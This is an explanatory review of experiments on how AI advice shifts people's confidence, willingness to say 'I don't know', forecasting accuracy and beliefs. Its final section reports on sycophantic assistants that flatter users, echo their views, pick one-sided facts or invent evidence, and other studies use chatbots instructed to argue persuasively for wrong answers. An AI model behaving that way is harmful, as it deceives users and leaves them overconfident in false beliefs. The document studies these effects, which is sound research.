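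AI advice can raise people's confidence even if it includes no probabilities. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip. In one study, they randomly assigned some of the 300 participants to receive AI advice, and those participants became more confident in the AI and in themselves. The researchers had removed an important step from each AI plan. People who took the advice wrote more detailed plans but didn't check the AI's output thoroughly and missed key information.

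AI help can make people overconfident or underconfident. *Cognitive Offloading to AI Distorts Confidence Calibration* reports an experiment on diagnostic decisions in which unaided people were the best calibrated. People who handed only the judgment to AI became overconfident, while those who also relied on it to remember information became underconfident. The direction of the error may depend on how much of the work people feel they did themselves.

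### Giving up "I don't know"

People who are unsure can avoid overconfidence by declining to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still do this when AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. Online text rarely mentions such details, and the model used in the experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got the questions wrong.

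| Study | Money at stake | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
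| 4 (advice shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 (advice shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model. The model failed to reply to about one request in ten, so Study 1b used wrong answers saved from Study 1a. "I don't know" answers became rare in both studies.

In Study 2, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When no money was at stake, average confidence was about 30 without AI and 76 with it. People were not explicitly asked for a probability, so these ratings can only be roughly compared with the share of correct answers. By that comparison, people without AI were close to calibrated as a group, since they were right 28% of the time, while those with AI were 66 points too confident.

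Some participants in Study 2 earned 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Under this rule, answering pays on average only if you have a better than even chance of being right. People with access to AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so it made sense for them to answer. But their confidence was too high, and the published rates imply that they lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with 8 cents for people without AI.

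Money still helped a little. In Study 2, people with money at stake asked the AI less often, 4.9 times out of six instead of 5.4, and got more answers right, but they didn't say "I don't know" significantly more often. Marcoccia and colleagues suspected that participants had forgotten the payment rule, or that asking for confidence had encouraged them to guess. So in Study 3 the researchers repeated the rule at every question and dropped the confidence ratings. With AI available, money now raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people who had money at stake but no AI.

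In Study 4, participants saw the advice automatically, and "I don't know" answers were just as rare as when people had to ask for it. This study is the closest to an AI summary above search results, although the advice was hard to ignore because participants saw it while answering a question on exactly that point.

Earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people usually move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice. Participants here evidently relied much more on the AI. Those with AI gave more answers than those without it but got fewer right in total, so some must have dropped answers they would otherwise have got right.

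These experiments can't measure the net effect of AI on accuracy, because the researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Following accurate advice is sensible, so researchers can detect overreliance on AI only when its advice is bad. But with an assistant that was nearly always right, the same drop in "I don't know" responses would have produced many more correct answers. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of these film questions correctly, although all three failed on the hardest.

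In an opinion poll, people who have no view of their own about an event could repeat an AI's estimate. The average belief among those who answered would then move toward that estimate, even if nobody who already had an opinion changed their mind.

### Cognitive surrender

An experiment can show both the benefits and the harm of following AI only if the advice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three such experiments, with 1,372 participants in total. They used questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a tempting answer comes to mind quickly but is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

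In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a version of ChatGPT. For each question, the researchers used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. People consulted it on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

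People working alone got 45.8% of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave round these differences to +25 and −15 percentage points. The figures include questions on which people never opened the chat, so the effect would probably be larger for someone who always asks.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny and treat it as their own judgment. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still directs the reasoning. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they adopted it 73% of the time. They rejected it and found the right answer 20% of the time, and otherwise gave a different wrong answer.

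The 73% figure probably overstates how much people deferred to the chatbot. Its wrong answers were the tempting ones, which many participants would have given without help. Someone who had already decided the ball costs 10 cents before the chatbot said so would count as having followed the AI. The drop in accuracy, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is better evidence because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

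People who trusted AI more used the chatbot more often and were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at rejecting its wrong answers. A limit of 30 seconds per question reduced accuracy whether or not the chatbot was right. If the same pattern holds outside the laboratory, wrong answers will do the most damage among the people who rely on AI most.

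Access to the chatbot also raised confidence. At the end of the first experiment, participants rated their overall confidence in their answers. The average was 65.3% for people working alone and 77.0% for those with the chatbot. Confidence wasn't significantly lower among people who happened to receive more wrong answers from the chatbot.

### How good the AI has to be

These figures give a rough estimate of how often an AI must be right before following it stops making people more overconfident. The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that the gains and losses from the first experiment stay the same however often the AI is right. If p is the share of questions on which it is right, then, in percentage points,

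change in accuracy = 25p − 15(1 − p) = 40p − 15

Accuracy improves if p, the share of the time the AI is right, is above 37.5%. If confidence always rises by 11.7 points, accuracy rises at least as much only when 40p − 15 is at least 11.7, so the AI must be right at least about 67% of the time.

| How often the AI is right | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in overconfidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
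| 30% | −3.0 | +11.7 | +14.7 |
| 37.5% | 0 | +11.7 | +11.7 |
| 50% | +5.0 | +11.7 | +6.7 |
| about 67% | +11.7 | +11.7 | 0 |
| 90% | +21.0 | +11.7 | −9.3 |
| 100% | +25.0 | +11.7 | −13.3 |

People become more accurate by following an AI that is right half the time, but they also become more overconfident. If they follow an AI that is right 90% of the time in exactly the same way, their accuracy still improves and their overconfidence falls. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), a summary of the research with comments from Shaw and Nave, notes that deferring to AI may be rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

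When the AI is right 67% of the time, overconfidence stops growing but doesn't disappear. People working alone were already overconfident by 19.5 points, since they were 65.3% confident but got 45.8% of the questions right. Even an AI that was always right would leave users about 6 points overconfident, mainly because they often didn't consult it.

The 67% threshold depends heavily on how much confidence rises. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave asked for confidence after every question instead of once at the end. Confidence was 82.2% with the chatbot and 77.5% without it, a rise of only 4.7 points. Using that rise and the third experiment's accuracy changes (+21.7 and −15.0) in the same calculation lowers the threshold to about 54%. But confidence may rise more when the AI is right more often. In the first experiment, each extra wrong answer lowered confidence by an estimated 1.1 points,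 though this could easily have been chance. Including this effect would raise the threshold to about 71%.

The threshold also depends on how well people do without help. Someone who would get 90% of the questions right alone has little to gain from the AI and a lot to lose, so the AI would have to be much better to be worth following. A 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong in the way a puzzle answer is, so we can't infer from these percentages how accurate an assistant's forecasts must be.

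### Whether people learn to discount a bad adviser

An unreliable assistant would do less harm if its users noticed its mistakes and stopped following it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether users do this over repeated conversations. Students first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, even a false one. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the student's group. In the fifth, it argued against the student's original answer.

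In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. This feedback made them less likely to follow an assistant that had been wrong, but most still did. After four conversations, the assistant changed the minds of 95% of students for whom it had always been right, 80% of those for whom it had been right half the time and 61% of those for whom it had always been wrong.

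Part of the reason is that the fifth question was one each student had been very unsure about, so about 40% would have been expected to switch even without persuasion. The conversations raised students' average confidence on these final questions from 21% to 76% but did not improve their accuracy, which went from 51% to 47%.

In the second experiment, 128 students received no feedback, and the assistant's record made no difference to whether they followed it. It persuaded 90% of students if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. The students still had some sense of its quality, since they rated the assistant that was always right as making fewer errors.

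A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and used a harder test. The final question was one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how often the assistant persuaded students in a full conversation.

| | Assistant previously always right | Assistant previously always wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
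| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

The difference in the bottom row could easily be chance. With feedback, students learned to discount the bad adviser, but they also came to trust the good one so much that its advice could lead two thirds of them to abandon a correct and confident belief. A good record makes an assistant's occasional mistakes more dangerous, although people may still benefit overall if those mistakes are rare enough.

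Some students saw only a one-line hint with the AI's answer and no argument. These hints persuaded students 17% of the time, compared with 42% for conversations. In a fourth experiment, people followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. People in these experiments relied heavily on the assistant from the start and did so less only when they saw it make mistakes. New users may therefore trust an assistant too much at first and need evidence of its mistakes to become more careful.

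People also became more selective in Shaw and Nave's third experiment when the researchers paid them for correct answers and told them immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. The chatbot was right or wrong at random, so they couldn't have learned which questions to trust it on. They must have checked its reasoning more carefully, which is possible with a logic puzzle but much harder with a half-remembered detail from a film. The experiment combined payment with feedback, so it can't separate their effects.

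Immediate and unambiguous feedback of this kind is rare outside the laboratory, especially for forecasts. A person who asks an assistant in March who will win an election in November has to wait eight months to check the answer, and may have forgotten the probability it gave by then. Even if they remember, a single result is weak evidence about the assistant.

An overconfident assistant can look reliable to someone who remembers only whether its forecasts were right, because the outcomes it favours may still happen more often than not. Users would need a long record of its forecasts to notice the overconfidence, and few people write down what a chatbot told them.

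## What happens to forecasts when people make them with AI help

Most of the experiments described so far used puzzles or trivia with known answers. A few researchers have instead given people an AI assistant while they forecast events whose outcomes nobody could look up yet. People usually forecast somewhat better with the assistant, but many still do worse than if they had copied its answer.

### Six questions and three assistants

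Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, analysed forecasts that 991 people made in November 2023. The participants forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead, such as the dollar–ruble exchange rate. All of them had to use a chatbot at least once, and chance decided which of three they got:

- a good-advice assistant, which was GPT-4-Turbo with instructions to reason like a superforecaster
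- an overconfident assistant, which was the same model with instructions to be too certain and to neglect base rates (how often similar things have happened before)
- a control assistant, which was an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast at all

The researchers measured how far each forecast was from the outcome. To compare questions with different units, such as dollars and migrants, they trimmed the most extreme errors and divided the rest by the standard deviation of the control group's errors on that question. The table shows the average errors (lower is better). The last two columns show how far off each GPT-4 assistant was when the researchers asked it directly.

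| Question | Control users | Good-advice users | Overconfident users | Good-advice AI alone | Overconfident AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US transport share index | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 | −6% | +13% |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 | +20% | +471% |
| Bitcoin hash rate | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 | −49% | +57% |
| Commercial flights in operation | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −4% | +46% |
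| AI papers published in a month | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 | −55% | +322% |
| Dollar–ruble rate | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 | −15% | +70% |
| All six | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 | | |
| All except bitcoin | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 | | |

Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower with the good-advice assistant and 28% lower with the overconfident one. The difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

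The bitcoin question had a large effect on this result. Participants had to forecast the network's hash rate, a measure of its computing power, and the median forecast was 100,000 times higher in the group with the overconfident assistant than in the others. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that many people in the other groups confused the hash rate with bitcoin's price in dollars. Without this question, the good-advice assistant reduced error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers chose this analysis only after seeing the data, so the ranking of the two assistants needs another test.

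Weaker forecasters did not gain more than stronger ones. The researchers measured skill by asking participants three quick probability questions and having them guess what other participants would answer. In the control group, people who scored well on this measure did only slightly better on the main questions, and that difference could be due to chance, so the measure may have been too crude to identify the better forecasters.

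### Why the overconfident assistant also helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the conversation itself helped, because a capable model willing to discuss numbers and uncertainty made people think harder. A simpler explanation is the scoring. People could enter any number, and some were wrong by factors of thousands. Someone with no idea how many commercial flights are in operation could be wrong by a factor of 100, so an answer 46% too high would be a large improvement. Users of the overconfident assistant had the lowest errors of any group on that question.

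The overconfident assistant was much less useful when its forecast was very bad or when people could make a fairly accurate forecast without it. Its forecast of migrant arrivals was nearly six times too high, and its users did about as well as the control group. They did worse than the control group on the exchange rate, where the current rate is a good starting point.

The results for the groups' combined forecasts fit this explanation. The researchers had expected AI help to make forecasts more alike, which can make a combined forecast less accurate, so they compared the groups' median forecasts. Over all six questions, the median forecast's error score was 0.55 for the control group, 0.52 for the group with the good-advice assistant and 0.41 for the group with the overconfident one. Without the bitcoin question, the scores were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28.

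On those five questions, the overconfident assistant nearly doubled the median error score while reducing the average individual error by 29%. That could happen if it prevented very large errors, which hardly affect a median, but pulled sensible guesses away from the truth. The description of the test doesn't make entirely clear whether the median scores are the errors of the median forecasts or the medians of people's errors. Either way, they measure accuracy, so we can't tell from them whether AI help made the forecasts less diverse. Schoenegger and colleagues remained largely agnostic about the effect on the crowd.

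With 991 participants, the experiment gives a fairly precise estimate of the effect on these six questions, but little evidence about other questions. Each GPT-4 assistant beat the control on five of the six, but if each question were a coin toss, an assistant would win at least five about 11% of the time. No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't rule out that all three assistants made people's forecasts worse. For the main questions, participants gave a single number instead of a probability or a range, so their answers don't show whether the overconfident assistant made its users overconfident.

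### Falling short of the AI's own forecasts

In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) asked 223 people, mostly students, to predict 24 results of an unpublished experiment on how people judge men and women who express anger at work. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then had 25 minutes to revise them using either a GPT-4 chatbot or ordinary web search.

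The median squared error fell from 0.27 to 0.23 with the chatbot and from 0.30 to 0.28 with web search. Only the chatbot improvement was statistically significant, but the two improvements did not differ significantly, so some of the gain may have come from people reconsidering their forecasts.

GPT-4 had a median error of 0.09 when it forecast alone, so the students closed less than a quarter of the gap between their error and the model's. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, people adopted most of the chatbot's answers. The students had already written down their own forecasts, which may have made them reluctant to change them, and some may never have asked the chatbot for numbers.

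In this experiment, people using AI became more accurate without their forecasts becoming much more alike. The squared error of the group's average forecast also fell, from 0.13 to 0.08 with the chatbot and from 0.17 to 0.13 with web search. The average squared error of individuals equals the squared error of the group's average forecast plus the dispersion of individual forecasts. The published figures therefore imply that dispersion fell only from 0.29 to 0.27 with the chatbot and from 0.40 to 0.35 with web search.

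Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, ran a small pilot with newer models. Participants worked in teams of three but made their own forecasts on live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The questions resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Some teams had no AI, and the others had one of four models, from small open ones to Gemini 3 Pro. Ming then sorted the AI users by how they had worked.

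| Forecaster | Number | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People without AI | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the AI to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the AI | 9 | 0.038 |
| AI models alone, on average | 4 | 0.055 |
| Market price | | 0.035 |

People who checked their own guesses with the AI scored worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time, so they must often have been confidently wrong. Ming's notes suggest that they used the model to reinforce their reasoning rather than to challenge it.

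The differences between these styles are weak evidence about how to use AI, because participants chose their own styles and Ming identified them afterwards. Comparing everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't is fairer. The group sizes and scores imply an average score of about 0.136 with AI and 0.147 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So access to AI may have done little for the average participant, even though the models alone were far more accurate.

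Among people working without AI, those with higher cognitive ability forecast better, but ability did not predict accuracy among those using AI. The nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI scored higher than other AI users on intellectual humility, curiosity and seeing things from other people's perspectives. Ming plans a larger trial that will assign people to a way of working where possible.

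Combining forecasts well is difficult even for a perfectly rational person who doesn't know how good the AI is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such a person can be sure of gaining from it. Let h be the share of the variance in the person's own forecasts that is noise. Let δ be the lowest covariance between the AI's forecasts and the truth that the person considers possible, and γ the highest possible covariance between the AI's errors and their own. With normally distributed errors, a rule for using the AI's forecast that is guaranteed to help exists only if

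γ < δh

If δ is 0.4 and half of the variance in someone's own forecasts is noise, γ must be below 0.2. For a better forecaster, whose variance is only one-fifth noise, γ must be below 0.08. People who already forecast well therefore need more assurance that the AI makes different mistakes from theirs. Byun and Wilder compared human and AI predictions on real forecasting questions and social-science experiments and found that the errors were positively correlated. Telling the models to look for factors that others may have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

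A person can still gain on average without such a guarantee. But as AI improves, the best way to combine the two forecasts may be to use only the AI's. Schoenegger and colleagues compare forecasting with chess, where they say a human could improve a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004, before computers became much stronger.

### Knowing when to defer

People gain from a better forecaster only if they realise that it is better than they are on the question at hand. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) tested how much this depends on people's own calibration in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*. They showed 732 people 160 photographs and asked for the probability that the person in each one was over 21. Most participants also saw an AI image classifier's probability for half of the photographs. The classifier was well calibrated and more accurate than about 94% of people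 working alone. The researchers told participants that it was better than the average person but worse than the best.

AI help raised people's accuracy at judging ages by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People who were less accurate on their own gained more. Among people of equal accuracy, those whose calibration was one standard deviation better gained an extra 1.4 points, a fifth of the average effect. The largest gains, nearly 10 points, went to people who were bad at the task but knew it.

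Overconfident people lost accuracy mainly by rejecting the AI when it was right, and underconfident people by following it when it was wrong. Nearly 80% of participants were overconfident without AI, and 68% of those who had AI would have done better by copying its answer every time.

AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between stronger and weaker participants (the 75th and 25th percentiles) by 34%. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have narrowed by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because the least accurate people also tended to be the worst calibrated. They based this estimate on differences between participants and did not change anyone's calibration, so it assumes that calibration training would have the same effect.

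The task was also easier to learn from than most forecasting because participants knew that the AI was calibrated and roughly how good it was, which chatbot users rarely know. If regular AI use makes people more confident in themselves, as some experiments in the previous section suggest, it could make them less willing to accept good advice later.

### Inflation and investments

There is less evidence on household finances. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) collected ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation in real time and found them largely inaccurate and out of date. When they prompted ChatGPT to forecast past periods as if they were still in the future, it did about as well as standard methods, perhaps because its training data included the outcomes. A household could still gain from an outdated forecast if its own guess was worse, but the gain would probably be much smaller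 than tests on past data suggest.

Many households may not have firm expectations about the economy before they consult an AI. Andre, Chopra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* that people often pay little attention to the economy and, when asked, give fragile answers only weakly linked to their decisions. An AI answer could easily change what such a person tells a pollster about inflation without changing what they buy or save.

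A trial with about 3,000 Americans, *Central Bank Communication, Conversational AI, and Macroeconomic Expectations*, should provide more direct evidence. Under its registered plan, a chatbot will describe the new Federal Reserve chair, Kevin Warsh, as favouring either tighter or looser monetary policy, in either a single exchange or a longer structured conversation. The researchers will then test whether participants' economic expectations change. The trial is due to end on 31 December 2026.

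*The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment in which 374 people made investment decisions with a chatbot, a search engine or no extra information. Those with the chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and stay in it. The chatbot also seemed to make investing feel less difficult and people more confident in their choices. People could also use it to confirm beliefs the experimenters had given them. Being more willing to invest isn't evidence that people forecast returns any better, though it may be good for many households.

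The advice may also lean toward optimism. Sabat (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs*, models AI replies to investors as starting from a "bullish default" and responding to the user's own view. If many investors receive replies with the same optimistic default, their average expectation could rise without any new information about companies. Even so, signals that included the replies were positively associated with short-term returns in the main analyses, though not in every sample or over every period.

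### Who would consult an AI forecast

In most of these experiments, the researchers provided the AI, and Schoenegger and colleagues excluded anyone who never used it. In ordinary life, people have to think of asking an AI. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) cites an OpenAI figure that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about personal finance. Many of their questions probably depend on a forecast, but people may not ask for one or accept it if given.

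In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026), Scott Alexander argued both for and against wide use of AI forecasting. His case for it begins with cost. After reading about a project to end respiratory infections such as the common cold, he asked an AI forecasting service for the chance that US infections would halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and put the chance at 7%. Another AI service gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks, so nobody would do it just to understand a news story. The similar answers are reassuring, but they may rest on much the same evidence, and nobody can check them until 2040.

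Alexander also expects people to trust AI forecasts more readily than human ones, partly because a figure like 11% can sound falsely precise from a person but natural from a machine. A well-known AI product could also build a reputation and still be available to everyone, whereas a famous human forecaster has limited time. He suggests a run of good AI forecasts could gradually restore some of the trust in expertise that experts lost through bad calls in the late 2010s and early 2020s.

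His main reason for doubt is that people already ignore good advice that takes almost no effort to get. He sees intelligent people, including some who build or invest in AI, posting opinions online that a quick check with a chatbot would show to be false. Governments also keep policies that, in his view, no honest expert supports, and advice from one more expert may not change that.

Alexander then gave an example from his own experience, in which he asked two AI services for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow AI development, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement was putting its money and energy into this cause. The services gave estimates of 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was outside the range that AI forecasters are probably good at, and admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's stubbornness.

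He may have been right to discount those forecasts. The evidence that AI can forecast well comes mostly from short-term questions with clear outcomes, and he points out that AI experts have sometimes beaten superforecasters at predicting how AI will develop. But anyone can use the same excuse to reject an unwelcome forecast about an unusual event. A good record on elections and interest rates won't settle the dispute, which is about whether that record applies to unusual events.

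Selective trust of this kind could make people overconfident even if the AI is well calibrated. Suppose someone gives a policy an 80% chance of success. If the AI's forecast is 90%, they move up to 85%, but if it is 40%, they decide the question is too unusual for AI and stay at 80%. Over many questions, they would become more certain when the AI's forecast supported their view and no less certain when it didn't.

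## What happens when the assistant agrees with the user

AI assistants tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Many of their answers therefore depend on what the user already seems to think, whereas an assistant that gave everyone the same answer would draw their beliefs together. Users who mistake a sycophantic assistant's agreement for an independent opinion become more certain without having learned anything.

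### Why assistants agree

Developers train assistants partly by having people compare or rate replies, which makes the assistants more likely to produce the kind people prefer. If people prefer replies that support their views, training rewards agreement as well as accuracy. A 2024 Anthropic paper quoted by Fortune (2026) concluded that sycophancy is a general behaviour of AI assistants and that these human preferences are probably part of the cause.

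In Naveed and Fain (2026), *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed topics such as the four-day working week with versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had instructions to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful. On five-point scales, people rated it about 0.8 points lower than the default version for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. But in a separate test, where a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, 81.9% of its final answers were right, compared with 59.6% for the default. A company that chose between them by user ratings would pick the less reliable one. People may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement, since the instructions changed both.

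### An echo counted as evidence

Suppose someone tells an assistant that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the assistant agrees. They assume the assistant is twice as likely to agree if the event will happen as if it won't. By Bayes' rule, this doubles their odds from 3:2 to 3:1, which raises their estimate to 75%. But a completely sycophantic assistant would have agreed either way, so its agreement is no evidence and they should have stayed at 60%.

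Suppose a whole public does this on many yes-or-no questions, half of which turn out "yes". On each question, 60% of people lean toward the right answer and 40% toward the wrong one, and everyone gives their own side a 60% chance. If each person is right on 60% of the questions, everyone starts out perfectly calibrated.

| Echoes heard | Confidence in own side | Share right | Calibration error | Brier score | Dispersion |
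| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 75% | 60% | 0.023 | 0.263 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 86% | 60% | 0.066 | 0.306 | 0.122 |
| 3 | 92% | 60% | 0.104 | 0.344 | 0.172 |

After the assistant echoes their view once, people score worse than if they had answered 50% every time. Resolution is the same as before because nobody has moved to the other side of 50%.

One echo makes the average belief slightly more accurate. For events that happen, the average rises from 52% to 55%, because more people leaned the right way to begin with. A poll average could therefore improve while everyone polled becomes overconfident. On a question where most people lean the wrong way, the same echo would push the average further from the truth.

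### How a rational person is misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, showed that this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly but doesn't know that the chatbot is biased. The person has seen some evidence, d₀, and gives each possible explanation h a probability, p(h | d₀). They choose one explanation, h*, with probability p(h* | d₀), and tell the chatbot about it.

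An unbiased chatbot ignores h* and replies with an example, d₁, drawn from how the world really works. The person then updates by Bayes' rule:

p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / Σ p(d₁ | h′) p(h′ | d₀)

The sum runs over all the explanations, h′. Over many such exchanges, the explanation that best predicts real examples wins.

A sycophantic chatbot instead draws d₁ from p(d | h*), the examples you would expect if h* were true. The person believes the example came from the world and updates in the same way. To find the average belief over many people, we multiply the updated belief after each example by the chance of seeing that example, then sum over all examples. That chance is Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), which equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel. The remaining terms sum to p(h | d₀), the belief people started with, so the average moves neither toward the truth nor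 away from it.

For example, suppose everyone gives explanation A a 60% chance and B 40%, and every example is twice as likely under one explanation as under the other. About 53% of people receive an example that favours A, and their confidence in A rises to 75%. The other 47% receive one that favours B, and their confidence in A falls to 43%. Average confidence in A is still 60%, whereas if A were true, an unbiased chatbot would have raised it to about 64%.

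If people keep discussing the explanation they first chose, they become nearly certain of it. Although they all began with the same belief, 60% end up nearly certain of explanation A and 40% of explanation B.

The average stays the same only because people name each explanation in proportion to how strongly they believe it. If everyone instead named the more likely one, they would all move toward A, and sycophancy would make the public more confident but not more divided.

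Knowing about an assistant's bias toward agreement reduces its effect but doesn't eliminate it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulated perfectly rational users who began 50% sure of a claim and had 100 exchanges with a bot. Almost none became 99% certain of something false when the bot was impartial, but half did when it always flattered their current view and could invent evidence.

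Restricting the bot to true facts made false certainty rarer, but the bot could still mislead simulated users by choosing which facts to mention. Users who knew that the bot might be sycophantic also did better. But when 10% to 50% of the bot's replies were sycophantic, they still reached false certainty more often than they did with an impartial bot. Above that range, the sycophancy became easier to detect. Chandra and colleagues chose the strength of the evidence arbitrarily, so their simulations can't be used to estimate how often real people would be misled.

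### Looking for a hidden rule

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The rule was that all three numbers are even. GPT-5.1 then showed participants another sequence, and they guessed again, for three rounds in all.

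Many people guess something narrower, such as "numbers that increase by two". The chatbot could confirm that guess with 8-10-12 or challenge it with 2-8-14, and both sequences fit the true rule. Participants got one of five kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Sequences that break the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
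| Enthusiastic praise, no instruction about sequences | 11.8% | not reported |
| Sequences that fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Unmodified chatbot | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the unmodified chatbot became more confident, but they found the rule about a fifth as often as people who saw random sequences. Of the people shown sequences that fit their guess, 8.4% found the rule, compared with 14.1% of those shown sequences that broke it, but this difference could be due to chance.

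These figures also give a rough idea of calibration. Confidence could not go below zero, so people in the random group must have started at 57% or more on average and ended at 43% or less. People with the unmodified chatbot probably started at a similar level, because participants were assigned to groups at random. If so, they ended at 62% or more on average, though only about 6% of them were right. About 16% of the random group gave no final rating, compared with 2% of those who saw confirming sequences, so part of the gap in confidence may reflect who dropped out.

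Batista and Griffiths note that a model may interpret a request for help with a hypothesis as a request to support it, or may produce examples that fit the conversation so far. Either way, the unmodified chatbot would mislead its users, though it may not have been trying to please them.

### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first, 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with GPT-4o. Some used a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some used one instructed to challenge them, and others used the unmodified model. A control group talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and added abortion,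 immigration and universal healthcare as topics.

*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised their certainty by 4.04 points. A disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme and lowered certainty. Unmodified GPT-4o did not significantly change how extreme attitudes were. These shifts are small, but each followed a single short conversation.

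People enjoyed the validating chatbots more and preferred to use them. They also considered these chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased, so the people who most need a warning may not notice a problem.

The third experiment tested one-sided facts and validation separately. The facts made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while validation made the conversation more enjoyable. In the rule puzzle, people who received enthusiastic praise also did no worse than those who used the unmodified chatbot. If a company made its assistant less flattering but the assistant still picked facts that suited its users, their calibration might therefore not improve much.

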